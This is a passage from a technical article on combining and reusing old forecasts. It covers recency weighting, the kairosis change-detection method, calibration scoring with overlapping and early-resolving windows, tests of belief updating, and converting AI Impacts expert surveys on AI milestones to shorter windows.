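How much weight the older answer deserves depends on how noisy the answers are and how much the person learned between them. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* gives the best weights for forecasts with correlated errors. If the old answer's error has variance a, the new answer's error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the best weight on the old answer is

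w = (b − c)/(a + b − 2c).

If both answers concern the same fixed claim and the new one makes perfect use of all the evidence, the old answer has the same error as the new one, plus an unrelated error from the news it lacked. So c equals b, and the old answer gets no weight.

Now add independent noise with variance v to each answer, and let d be the average squared change that the news justified. Both variances rise by v while the covariance stays the same, which gives

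w = v/(d + 2v).

The table shows the results with v set to 1. The last three columns give the squared error that noise and missing news add, beyond the error of a forecast that uses the evidence perfectly.

| Effect of news (d) | Best weight on old answer | Added error, best weight | Added error, simple average | Added error, new answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
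| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Suppose two judgements of the same question, made on different dates, have independent errors with variance v, and the correct forecast changes between those dates by an amount whose expected square is d. If nothing has happened between the two dates, averaging the judgements halves the error variance. The simple average is more accurate than the newer judgement alone as long as d is less than 2v. After major news, the average can be much less accurate than the newer judgement.

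The best weight for an older forecast can also be negative. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, sees evidence that justifies 40%, but moves only to 30%. If they reliably move only half as far as they should, an analyst should double the revision by giving the new forecast a weight of 2 and the old one a weight of −1. Averaging the two would give 25% and increase the error.

### Recency rules for crowds

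Forecasting platforms rarely know how noisy each person's forecasts are, so they use simple rules that favour recent forecasts. One rule keeps only each person's latest forecast. This removes most of the double counting from one person's repeated forecasts, but it keeps the forecasts of people who answered once and never came back. It also requires the platform to know who made each forecast.

Exponential decay keeps every forecast but multiplies its weight by a constant factor for each day that passes, or for each later forecast. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that combines this kind of decay with extra weight for people who have forecast well before. The method then "extremizes" the average, moving it away from 50%. The usual reason for extremizing is that each person holds only part of the evidence. This doesn't apply to one person's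 old and new forecasts, because the new one normally includes the evidence behind the old.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has long published a recency-weighted median, in which a forecast's weight depends on how many forecasts came after it, not on how many days have passed. This suits questions where people respond quickly to news. In a month with few new forecasts, though, a forecast from the month before keeps most of its weight, even if the deadline is now much closer.

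Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, examine how to balance recency against crowd size. They use data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which volunteers predicted geopolitical events several weeks or months ahead, and from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers a few economic indices up to several years ahead. They expect individual forecasts to become more accurate as the outcome approaches and information accumulates. A person who often forecasts late may therefore appear more skilled than someone who forecast the same events early, so the paper also considers ways to estimate skill that allow for timing.

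One suggested rule is to use only the most recent 20% of forecasts. On a question with 1,000 forecasts, that leaves 200, enough to average out most of the noise in individual forecasts, but on a question with 15 it leaves only three. The rule also discards the same share whether the last important news came yesterday or a year ago.

### Kairosis

Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2025), in *Kairosis*, developed a method that tries to infer from the forecasts themselves when the crowd's opinion last changed, without requiring the forecasters' identities. The method numbers the forecasts from 1 to R in order of arrival and has five steps.

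Let p be the probability that something changes the crowd's beliefs between any two consecutive forecasts. If the last change came at forecast r, there was no change in the R − r gaps after it, so the prior probability that the last change came at r is p(1 − p)^(R − r). Hassoun and colleagues set p to 1/10.

**A comparison of the forecasts before and after.** The method sorts the forecasts into five equal bins, from 0–20% to 80–100%. For each possible date of the last change, it counts the forecasts in each bin before and after that date. It then calculates how probable each set of counts would be if all the forecasts in it came from a single distribution. For a set of N forecasts with nₖ in bin k, this probability is

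[Γ(A)/Γ(N + A)] × ∏ Γ(nₖ + αₖ)/Γ(αₖ),

where αₖ is a number of imaginary forecasts in bin k that represent prior beliefs, A is their total, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The formula gives a higher probability to forecasts that agree. With one imaginary forecast per bin, four forecasts in a single bin are six times as probable as two in each of two bins. Hassoun and colleagues use one per bin for the period after the change. For the period before it, they add one imaginary forecast, spread evenly over the bins, for every real one. This allows for more variation in a long history, which may contain several earlier changes.

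To get a posterior for the date of the last change, the method multiplies each candidate date's prior by the probabilities of the two sets of counts, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

A forecast's weight is the probability that the last change came before it, which is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the possible change dates up to that point. Pesaran and colleagues' robust weights for data also average over possible change dates, but with every date equally likely.

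The weighted median is the original forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast to the highest, first pass half their total.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrate the calculation with simulated forecasts and only three candidate dates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

| | Change at 0.2 | Change at 0.5 | Change at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −5.3 | −4.6 | −3.5 |
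| Log probability of earlier forecasts | −14.8 | −26.3 | −52.0 |
| Log probability of later forecasts | −50.7 | −34.4 | −13.1 |
| Total | −70.7 | −65.4 | −68.7 |
| Posterior probability | 0.5% | 95.9% | 3.7% |
| Weight of forecasts made just after | 0.005 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

The latest date has the highest prior probability, but splitting the forecasts there leaves both high and low ones in the earlier group. Splitting them at the middle date gives two fairly concentrated groups, so that date gets almost all the posterior probability. Forecasts made before it therefore get almost no weight.

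For a Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, Hassoun and colleagues calculated each forecast's weight as of October 10, 2017. A burst of forecasts in early August had changed the distribution. Forecasts made after the burst got weights between 0.8 and 1, while earlier ones got less than 0.25.

### Results on 650 Metaculus questions

Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 yes-or-no questions that were open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts on average. They scored each rule on three evenly spaced dates while each question was open. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) and a skill score for the weighted median (higher is better).

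| Rule | Brier score, median | Brier score, mean | Skill, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
| Most recent 20% | 0.143 | 0.144 | −0.135 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 | −0.211 |

Kairosis had the best median, with a Brier score about 4% lower than the plain median's. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the uncertainty on the skill score is only 0.009. Neither of the simpler recency rules improved on the plain median.

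The skill scores make those two rules look worse than the Brier scores do. On each question, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the rule's Brier score to the plain median's. Suppose an event doesn't happen, the plain median was 2%, and a recency rule's forecast was 4%. Both forecasts were good, and their Brier scores differ by only 0.0012, but the rule's skill score is −3. Questions on which the crowd was nearly certain and right can therefore dominate the average skill score.

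The test also put exponential decay at a disadvantage. Hassoun and colleagues set its rate to match the prior in kairosis, so each forecast's weight fell by 10% whenever another arrived. The last seven forecasts then had more than half of the total weight, even if several hundred came before them. Hassoun and colleagues report that this rate is close to the best for both exponential decay and kairosis. But the plain median, which is the same rule with no decay, scored better, so a slower decay would probably have done better too.

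Kairosis has other limits. It repeats the crowd's mistakes, as Hassoun and colleagues show with four questions. It also can't detect changes within a bin, so it would treat 3% and 15% as the same, even though the second is five times the risk. Forecasters would need narrower bins at the low end for questions about rare events. The calculation considers only one change at a time because the number of combinations grows too quickly with more.

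In a preliminary test on more than 200 questions about continuous quantities, the kairosis median again did best. Its skill score was 0.042, with an uncertainty of 0.027, so this evidence is weaker.

### Rolling forward before weighting

Recency rules change how much an old forecast counts, but not its time span. In the running example, the old forecast gave the event a 30% chance by month 18. Under a constant hazard, a second forecaster with the same view of the risk would give 23.5% today. Averaging the two gives 26.7%, which is too high because the first forecast still includes six months that have passed.

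A recency rule that drops the old forecast gives the right answer, 23.5%, but relies on one person's judgement. If the forecaster first rolls the old forecast forward, both forecasts become 23.5% for the fixed date, or 16.3% for the next 12 months. The forecaster can then average them and keep the benefit of two opinions.

The forecaster should convert every forecast to today's window before reducing the weight of those that don't reflect important news or that the same person has since replaced. Otherwise, an old forecast might get a low weight merely because its window was longer, even though its hazard estimate was still sound.

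For questions about whether something will last, the adjustment raises the older probability instead of lowering it. If a forecaster in May 2017 had given Trump an 80% chance of still being president on February 1, 2019, that probability would rise to 84% by October 10, 2017, assuming a constant hazard, if he was still in office and there was no other news.

Rolling forward also matters for methods that detect changes in a crowd's beliefs. At month 12 in the running example, a forecaster whose view hasn't changed would give 8.5%, down from 30%. Kairosis puts these two numbers in different bins. If a whole crowd moved this way, the method could identify a change in beliefs when only the time left had changed.

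Older forecasts of whether an event will happen by a deadline cover longer windows, which makes it harder to estimate how much recency rules gain from fresh news. At month 12, averaging the old 30% with the current 8.5% gives 19.3%, which is 10.7 percentage points too high. That error adds about 0.011 to the expected Brier score, nearly twice the gap between kairosis and the plain median on the 650 questions. Some of those questions had deadlines, such as whether Russia would expand by armed conflict before 2020, so part of the gain from kairosis may come from discarding forecasts with longer windows.

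A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring the same forecasts four ways, with and without rolling forward, and with and without a recency rule. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Average Brier score | Equal weights | Recency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as made | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Forecasts rolled forward | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Here the recency rule gains 0.008 on the original forecasts but only 0.003 after rolling them forward. That 0.003 is the benefit of newer information minus the loss from relying on fewer people. The other 0.005 came from correcting for elapsed time.

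The researcher would have to choose the hazard model before seeing the scores, and repeat the test with several others. If the model is wrong, rolling older judgements forward leaves some of the elapsed-time error in place, and the recency rule's measured gain will include removing that error. Questions about elections and other events with a set date would provide a check, since the passage of time alone doesn't change the probability. If a recency rule improves scores as much on those questions as on questions with deadlines, most of its value probably comes from news.

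### How much people and models revise

How much weight an old forecast should get also depends on whether people revise by the right amount. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large revisions.

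Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct, so a forecaster wouldn't necessarily improve by making every revision smaller.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how far a good forecaster's probability should move in total. Under this principle, successive revisions are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the whole change from the first forecast to the outcome. For a claim that starts at 30%, this is

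0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21,

including the final jump to 0 or 1. A person who revises often has to make smaller revisions on average to stay within this total. This may explain part of the link between frequency and size.

Noise raises the total, to about 0.27 over twelve monthly revisions if each answer has an independent random error of about five percentage points. If people revise too little, their later revisions tend to go in the same direction as earlier ones, and the total falls below 0.21.

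By the same reasoning, comparing answers from two stages across many questions with set dates gives an estimate of the best weight for a person's old answer. Suppose the average squared revision is 0.010 (a typical change of ten points), while the average of p(1 − p), a measure of remaining uncertainty, falls by 0.006. News then accounts for 0.006 of the movement, which is d, and noise for 0.004. Each answer contributes half of the noise, so v is 0.002 and the best weight on the old answer is 0.20. This assumes that the two answers are equally noisy and that their errors are independent.

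Language models seem to revise forecasts less reliably than human crowds, at least in tests of small models. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news headlines to create 1,613 test cases. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each question with and without the headline, and compared the change in the model's confidence with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

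The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in 21% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and on how Yuan and colleagues measured confidence. The mean squared difference between the models' changes and the crowd's was 0.023 to 0.027, so a typical error was about 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's probabilities for this comparison, so the errors don't translate directly into percentage points. On average, the models' confidence was further from the crowd's after the headline than before it.

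Part of the mismatch may come from the test's design. The models stated their confidence on a ten-point scale, which can't show a shift of two or three percentage points. The headline may also not have moved the crowd, since Yuan and colleagues chose it for its similarity to a forecaster's comment. When they asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The test also measures agreement with the crowd, not accuracy, and is weak evidence about the much larger models forecasters can now use.

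Giving the models more evidence didn't reliably help. When Yuan and colleagues supplied all the news since the question opened instead of the latest headline, agreement fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30% for the two larger reasoning models. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement. Yuan and colleagues describe the models' revisions as often inconsistent or too cautious. Enlarging a model's revisions would easily correct consistent caution, but if the revisions often go in the wrong direction, it would also enlarge the errors.

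## Calibration and scoring when forecast windows overlap

To test a method of handling old evidence, a forecaster has to compare stated probabilities with outcomes. Rolling forecasts make this harder because each window shares most of its months with the next and some forecasts resolve long before others.

In Foretell's six-month rolling format, a forecast from month 1 covers months 2 to 7. If the event first happens in month 9, the forecasts from months 3 to 8 resolve positively at once, while those from months 1 and 2 resolve negatively. Someone who answered 15% every month gets a Brier score of 0.0225 for each of the first two forecasts and 0.7225 for each of the next six, so a single event produces six bad scores.

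### How many independent tests there are

Suppose the event can recur and its hazard is low and constant. Two forecasts made k months apart, each with a window of h months, share h − k months, and the correlation between their outcomes is about 1 − k/h. For consecutive six-month windows it is 5/6. These correlations multiply the variance of an average of many monthly outcomes by about

1 + 2Σ(1 − k/h) = h,

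where the sum runs from k = 1 to h − 1. Sixty monthly forecasts are therefore worth about ten independent tests if the windows last six months, and about five if they last 12.

In the running example, suppose the forecaster forgets to convert the old 30% and repeats it every month for five years, when the true 12-month probability is 16.3%. An analyst who treats the 60 outcomes as independent would calculate a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so the 13.7-point gap would look conclusive. Accounting for the overlap raises the standard error to about 16 points, so five years of forecasts on one question are too few to detect even an error this large.

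Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because they are all predicting the same outcomes. Krüger and Plett show in a simple model of GDP growth that two forecast errors are independent if the periods from each forecast to the end of its target year don't overlap. When forecasts are made up to two years ahead, even errors for neighbouring target years can be correlated.

When outcomes are correlated, forecasters can also improve their chance of topping a ranking by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about US politics in 2025, when the next presidential election looks like a toss-up. Someone who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is more likely to top the ranking than a calibrated forecaster. Overlapping windows create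 the same incentive. Six consecutive monthly forecasts with six-month windows cover 11 months. If the six-month risk is 15%, a forecaster who answers 0% each time has a 74% chance of a perfect score.

An analyst can allow for overlap in several ways.

To avoid overlapping windows, the analyst can keep only the forecasts from months 1, 7, 13 and so on. This loses almost no information about the average outcome, but the result depends on the starting month. The analyst can repeat the calculation for all six starting months and average the results, as long as the standard error reflects ten tests, not sixty.

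In block resampling, the analyst draws blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement, until they add up to the length of the original record, then recalculates the calibration error. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions estimates the uncertainty in that error. The blocks should be longer than the forecast window, so that most overlapping forecasts stay together. Sixty months contain only five separate 12-month blocks, too few for a reliable estimate, so this method suits longer records or sets of many questions, where the analyst can resample whole questions.

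**Standard errors that permit serial correlation.** The Newey–West method estimates the variance of an average as

(1/n)[γ₀ + 2Σ(1 − k/(L + 1))γₖ],

where γₖ is the covariance between results k periods apart and L is the largest gap included. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, set L to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded down. That gives L = 3 for 60 forecasts, which may be enough for forecasts one period ahead like theirs. With 12-month windows, outcomes up to 11 months apart are correlated, and L = 3 would give a standard error only about 57% of the right size, even if the analyst knew the covariances exactly. Raising L to 11 gives about 85%, but the analyst then has to estimate more covariances from the same short record.

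None of these methods creates new information. To learn much about calibration within a few years, a forecaster needs many questions whose outcomes are largely unrelated.

### Questions that resolve early

A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve positively at any time before then, but negatively only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 separate events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and each event has a constant hazard rate.

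| Years since the forecasts | Happened | Did not happen by deadline | Still open | Share of resolved questions that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 0 | 81 | 100% |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 100% |
| 9 | 46 | 0 | 54 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

After three years, anyone who looks only at resolved questions will conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious. A rival who gave every event 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.01 on the 19 resolved questions, compared with the first forecaster's 0.25. Once all 100 questions had resolved, the rival's average would be 0.41.

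A steady supply of new questions doesn't remove the bias. If a platform adds 100 of these questions every year for 12 years, by the end about 403 will have resolved positively and 150 negatively. That means 73% of the resolved questions resolved positively, even though every forecast of 50% was right.

For questions about whether something will last, the bias is in the opposite direction. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was scored in 2025, the answer had to be "no". A forecaster who knows the scoring date can deduce this, which matters when researchers test language models on past questions. Paleka and colleagues found that events that resolved early made up at least 3.8% of a 2024 dataset from Halawi and colleagues. In a 2025 dataset from Tao and colleagues, at least 10%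 of questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

The simplest remedy is to wait until a cohort's deadline has passed and then score all its questions, including those that resolved early. Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule for tests on past questions: use only questions for which every possible outcome could be checked on the scoring date.

The same rule works for rolling questions. When the event happens in month 9 of Foretell's example, an analyst who calculates calibration at the end of that month should include only the forecasts from months 1 to 3, because their six-month windows have ended. The event also resolves the forecasts from months 4 to 8, but they would still be open if it hadn't happened, so the analyst should add each one when its window ends, the last in month 14.

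Waiting ten years for a result is often impractical, but survival analysis can use questions that are still open, which statisticians call censored observations. The analyst adds up the cumulative hazard that each forecast implied for the time its question was open. If the forecasts are right, this total should on average equal the number of events. A ten-year probability of 50% corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.0693 per year, and the 100 questions are open for about 271 question-years during the first three years. The expected number of events is 271 × 0.0693, or 18.8, close to the 19 that happened. The rival's 90% forecasts imply a hazard of 0.230 and about 62 events, so the analyst can detect the exaggeration after three years.

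This method tests the assumed timing as well as the forecasts. If the hazard rose in a straight line from zero, a 50% ten-year forecast would imply only six events in the first three years. An analyst who saw 19 couldn't tell whether the forecasts were too low or the events had come early. The method also assumes that the platform doesn't withdraw questions because their outcomes have started to look more or less likely.

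### What each error looks like on a calibration chart

A calibration chart groups forecasts by stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency. The table gives the expected results for three mistakes in handling old evidence. The first two columns of results assume constant hazards, and the second also assumes that the forecasts would have been right before the hazard doubled. In the last column, every event has a true yearly probability of 30%, and the forecaster uses the share of the past four years in which it happened as the forecast.

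| Stated probability | 24-month forecast used for 12 months | Hazard has doubled since the data | Only four years of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 13.4% | 43.8% | 30% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 30% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 93.8% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Reusing a forecast without converting it to the new question's time span produces a consistent bias. In the running example, events with a stated probability of 30% happen 16.3% of the time, and more data won't close the gap. The bias is largest at a stated probability of 75%, where it reaches 25 percentage points. If the old forecast covered a shorter window than the new question, the points on the calibration plot would lie above the diagonal.

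Stale evidence also gives one-sided errors, but they begin at the break and shrink as the forecaster collects newer data. Suppose the rate in the earlier 23-year event record really did rise from 0.1 to 0.67 per year. The correct probability for the next year would be 49%, but weighting all 23 years equally gives 15.7%.

An analyst can't distinguish these two mistakes using the chart alone, because a hazard that has halved since the data were collected gives exactly the same curve as a window twice as long as it should be. They have to check the spans and dates of the original forecasts. If the errors depend on the span of the old evidence, conversion is the likely problem. If the errors start at a particular date and affect all spans, a break is more likely. A single chart for the whole record may also hide breaks in opposite directions, because their errors cancel.

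Keeping too little data leaves the average forecast correct but makes individual forecasts too extreme. In the last column's example, the forecaster sees no events in 24% of the four-year periods and answers 0%, and sees three in 8% of them and answers 75%. This noise adds 0.053 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.011 with 20 years of data. In practice, events have different true probabilities, so the calibration line rises, but less steeply than the diagonal. Forecasters who exaggerate also produce a line like this, but recalculating the forecasts with a longer window shows whether the shortage of data was responsible.

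Counting old judgements twice makes the average move too little when news arrives. High forecasts then tend to be too low and low forecasts too high, so the calibration curve is steeper than the diagonal.

### Tests on the path of forecasts

Calibration charts treat each forecast separately. When a forecaster updates the same fixed-date probability several times, an analyst can also test whether the changes make sense.

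Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the limit on total revision described earlier into a test. They compare movement, the sum of squared changes in the probability, with the reduction in uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives. For one update, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to

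(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

Under conservation of expected evidence, this difference averages zero. A positive average means that forecasts tend to move back towards 50%. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, overreaction to news and neglect of earlier evidence generally cause too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias generally cause too little.

They applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, a difference of more than four standard errors after allowing for correlation within each person and each event. Random reporting error seems an unlikely explanation, since it would need a standard deviation of about 13 points when the forecast was 50%. The tendency also persisted among people who forecast more than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in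 the first and second halves of a year.

A single path provides little evidence about whether a forecaster moves too little, especially for a question with a deadline. In the running example, suppose the forecaster updates the 30% monthly with a constant hazard and no other news. If the event never happens, which is 70% likely, the probability falls to zero in 24 small steps. Total movement is only 0.004, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.21. If the event does happen, a large jump makes movement about 0.69 on average, and the probability-weighted average of the two cases is 0.21. A sample of paths where the event never happens could therefore make a perfect forecaster appear to update far too little. Augenblick and Rabin (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021) recommend using the test only when total movement across all paths is at least 3, which would take about 15 questions like this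 one.

An analyst can also check whether certain kinds of update cause the problem. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) tests whether excess movement depends on how informative the evidence is, using a measure of signal strength known in advance.

Under a related standard in Regnier's *Efficient probability sequences* (2014), a series of forecasts is efficient if nobody could improve the latest one using only the earlier ones. The latest forecast must be calibrated, and the earlier ones must add no information. Revisions must average zero, and one revision must not predict the next. Regnier later used tests of this kind in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* and found that the US National Hurricane Center's wind forecasts and statistical election forecasts could be improved without new predictors.

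Regnier explicitly excludes rolling forecasts, and the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for New York City during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 show why. The table gives the probability of winds above 34 knots in two series. Every forecast in the first series is for the day that began on the morning of October 29, while in the second the target day moves, always beginning two mornings after the forecast.

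| Forecast issued | October 29 | Two days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| October 25 | 14% | Below 1% |
| October 26 | 31% | 6% |
| October 27 | 42% | 42% |
| October 28 | 80% | Below 1% |
| October 29 | 92% | Below 1% |
| October 30 | Happened | Below 1% |

The second series has total movement of about 0.3 but begins and ends with almost no uncertainty, so Augenblick and Rabin's test would show a large excess of movement. But the probability rose to 42% because the window reached the day of the storm, and fell the next day because the window moved past it, not because the forecaster's beliefs changed. The same problem affects a 12-month rolling probability when the hazard rises or falls.

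To test rolling forecasts, an analyst needs forecasts for periods with fixed dates. Foretell's other new format, the rolling multi-window question, has suitable periods, although Foretell designed it for quantities such as startup funding. Forecasters give estimates for several consecutive periods, such as six half-years. When one period ends, a new one follows the last, and the others keep their dates. If forecasters gave event probabilities this way, an analyst could track the forecasts for each half-year and still combine two half-years into a 12-month forecast.

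If only the rolling probabilities are available, the analyst can use a stated hazard model to convert each one to the next forecast's window, then compare the result with that forecast. The differences should average zero among questions still open. If they don't, the forecaster could be updating badly or the hazard model could be wrong.

### Corrections that change over time

A forecaster who finds a consistent error can correct future forecasts for it. If the error changes, the correction has to change too, and the forecaster again has to decide how much old evidence to keep.

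Wu and Griffin studied this for forecasts of whole distributions. Their method applies a curve to the forecast's cumulative probabilities, so that a stated 10% chance of a value below some level might become 15%. They tried a curve with two parameters, which can correct a bias or a wrong spread, and a more flexible one. They compared three ways to estimate each curve:

- A static correction fits one curve to all past results and re-estimates it at intervals.
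- An adaptive correction adjusts the curve after each outcome, and combines fast and slow versions according to their recent performance.
- The third adds a neural network that adjusts the curve according to the shape of the current forecast, before the outcome is known.

In simulations, the static correction was best when the error stayed the same. The adaptive correction kept reacting to noise, which lowered its log score (the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome) by 0.015 to 0.021 per period. It also did worse than the static correction in two scenarios where the error changed, because much of the error was persistent and the rest was hard to follow. It did better only when forecasts switched between being too narrow and too wide. Those errors largely cancelled over the whole record, so the static correction changed little, and the adaptive one beat it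 by 0.072 or 0.091 per period, depending on the curve.

Even there, when the forecasts became too wide, the static and adaptive corrections barely improved them for at least 30 periods. The neural network version improved the forecasts immediately because their shape changed at the same time.

The gains on real data were smaller. For monthly returns on nine currencies, the main set of forecasts was already close to calibrated, and no correction significantly improved its log score. For quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the original forecasts were usually too high. All six corrections made the distributions pass the tests for an even spread of outcomes, but none significantly improved the log score. On a shorter evaluation window, the static corrections lowered the log score by 0.07 to 0.13 per quarter. These results fit Wu and Griffin's proof that the expected gain in log score can't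 exceed the initial miscalibration.

Rolling forecasts of events would be harder to correct this way. Wu and Griffin's method learns from each outcome before the next forecast, but the outcome of a 12-month forecast may not be known for a year. They suggest delaying the updates for longer horizons, but leave this to future work. The delay has to apply to positive and negative outcomes alike. If a forecaster updates the correction as soon as an event happens but waits 12 months to record that one didn't, early-resolution bias will push the corrected probabilities too high.

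### Moving a correction to another horizon

Short forecasts resolve sooner, so a forecaster might want to use errors on 3-month questions to correct 12-month forecasts. Whether this works depends on the cause of the errors.

Suppose a forecaster always estimates the hazard at twice its true level. They state 30% for 12 months when the correct probability is 16.3%, and 8.5% for three months when it is 4.4%. Halving the cumulative hazard corrects both forecasts, so this kind of correction transfers exactly between windows of different lengths. A correction in percentage points doesn't transfer, because subtracting the 13.7 points that fix the 12-month forecast would make the three-month probability negative.

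If the forecaster has the timing wrong, even a correction to the hazard won't transfer between forecasts of different lengths. Suppose 30% is right for 12 months, but nearly all the risk comes just before a deadline at the end of the year. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard will state 8.5% for the first three months, when the true figure is close to zero. The three-month forecasts need a large correction even though the 12-month forecast needs none.

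Krüger and Plett's ranges for GDP growth performed well, which is some evidence that neighbouring horizons can share information about forecast errors. But their method allowed the size of the errors to vary with distance from the target. In their model of German growth, the typical error was almost constant up to 10 weeks ahead, rose steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks, and levelled off beyond about 80. A correction to the width of a ten-week forecast range would therefore be a poor guide to the width needed a year ahead. Their results also concern the spread of a quantity, so they are of little use for estimating the probability of a rare event.

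A forecaster can test whether a calibration correction works for longer windows by fitting it to three-month questions and scoring it on 12-month questions about other events. Until enough of the 12-month questions have reached their deadlines, it is safer to apply only part of the correction and publish the uncorrected probability beside it.

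## Reusing old expert surveys about AI milestones

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. Most of the answers cover 10 to 50 years. A forecaster who wants a probability for the next few years has to convert them to a shorter window and judge how much has changed since each survey.

### Two framings of the same question

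*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

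Half of the respondents got a fixed-years framing, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities framing, which asks how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table gives the 2023 answers before any processing, as Adamczewski (2024) lists them in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question about HLMI | Median answer | 15th to 85th percentile |
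|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |

If a survey asked for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years, a forecaster can convert the answer to a probability by a fixed date by counting from when the survey was taken. For example, "within ten years" means "by October 2033" if the expert answered in October 2023, but "by the summer of 2032" if the expert answered in the summer of 2022. The forecaster then needs a hazard model to estimate the probability for a shorter window within those ten years.

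When a survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years, each person's answers cover different time spans. Averaging the years isn't useful because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, for example, was 1,310 years. The forecaster can instead use the median, or fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the probabilities for a given date. AI Impacts fits curves, using a gamma distribution. This can match only two of a person's three answers exactly, but Adamczewski found that more flexible curves hardly changed the combined result.

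Choosing between the mean and the median has a larger effect, especially on short windows. The mean answer for ten years was 18.3%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave high probabilities. For every milestone Adamczewski examined, the mean curve started above the median and later fell below it. A five-year forecast taken from the mean therefore depends heavily on a minority who expect HLMI soon.

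The two framings produced timelines that differ by about a factor of two. In the table, the median fixed-probabilities answers reach a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after 20, while the median fixed-years answers take ten and 40 years. After fitting curves, Grace and colleagues got 17 years for a 50% chance from the fixed-probabilities group and 34 from the fixed-years group. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from who answered. Fixed-years answers were also systematically later in 2016 and 2022.

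### The four waves

AI Impacts combines both framings in its published results. It ran the latest wave in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the 50% year, assuming a constant hazard.

| Wave | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Implied chance in any five years |
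|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 7.4% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 8.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 13.4% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 17.5% |

(The 2022 figure is from Grace and colleagues; Portfolio gives 2059.)

The constant hazard fits the 2023 results reasonably well. Given a 50% chance within 24 years, it implies a 10% chance within 3.6 years, and the published curve reaches 10% in 2027, about four years after the survey. It fits the 2022 results slightly less well, implying a 10% chance within 5.8 years, compared with seven years in the published results.

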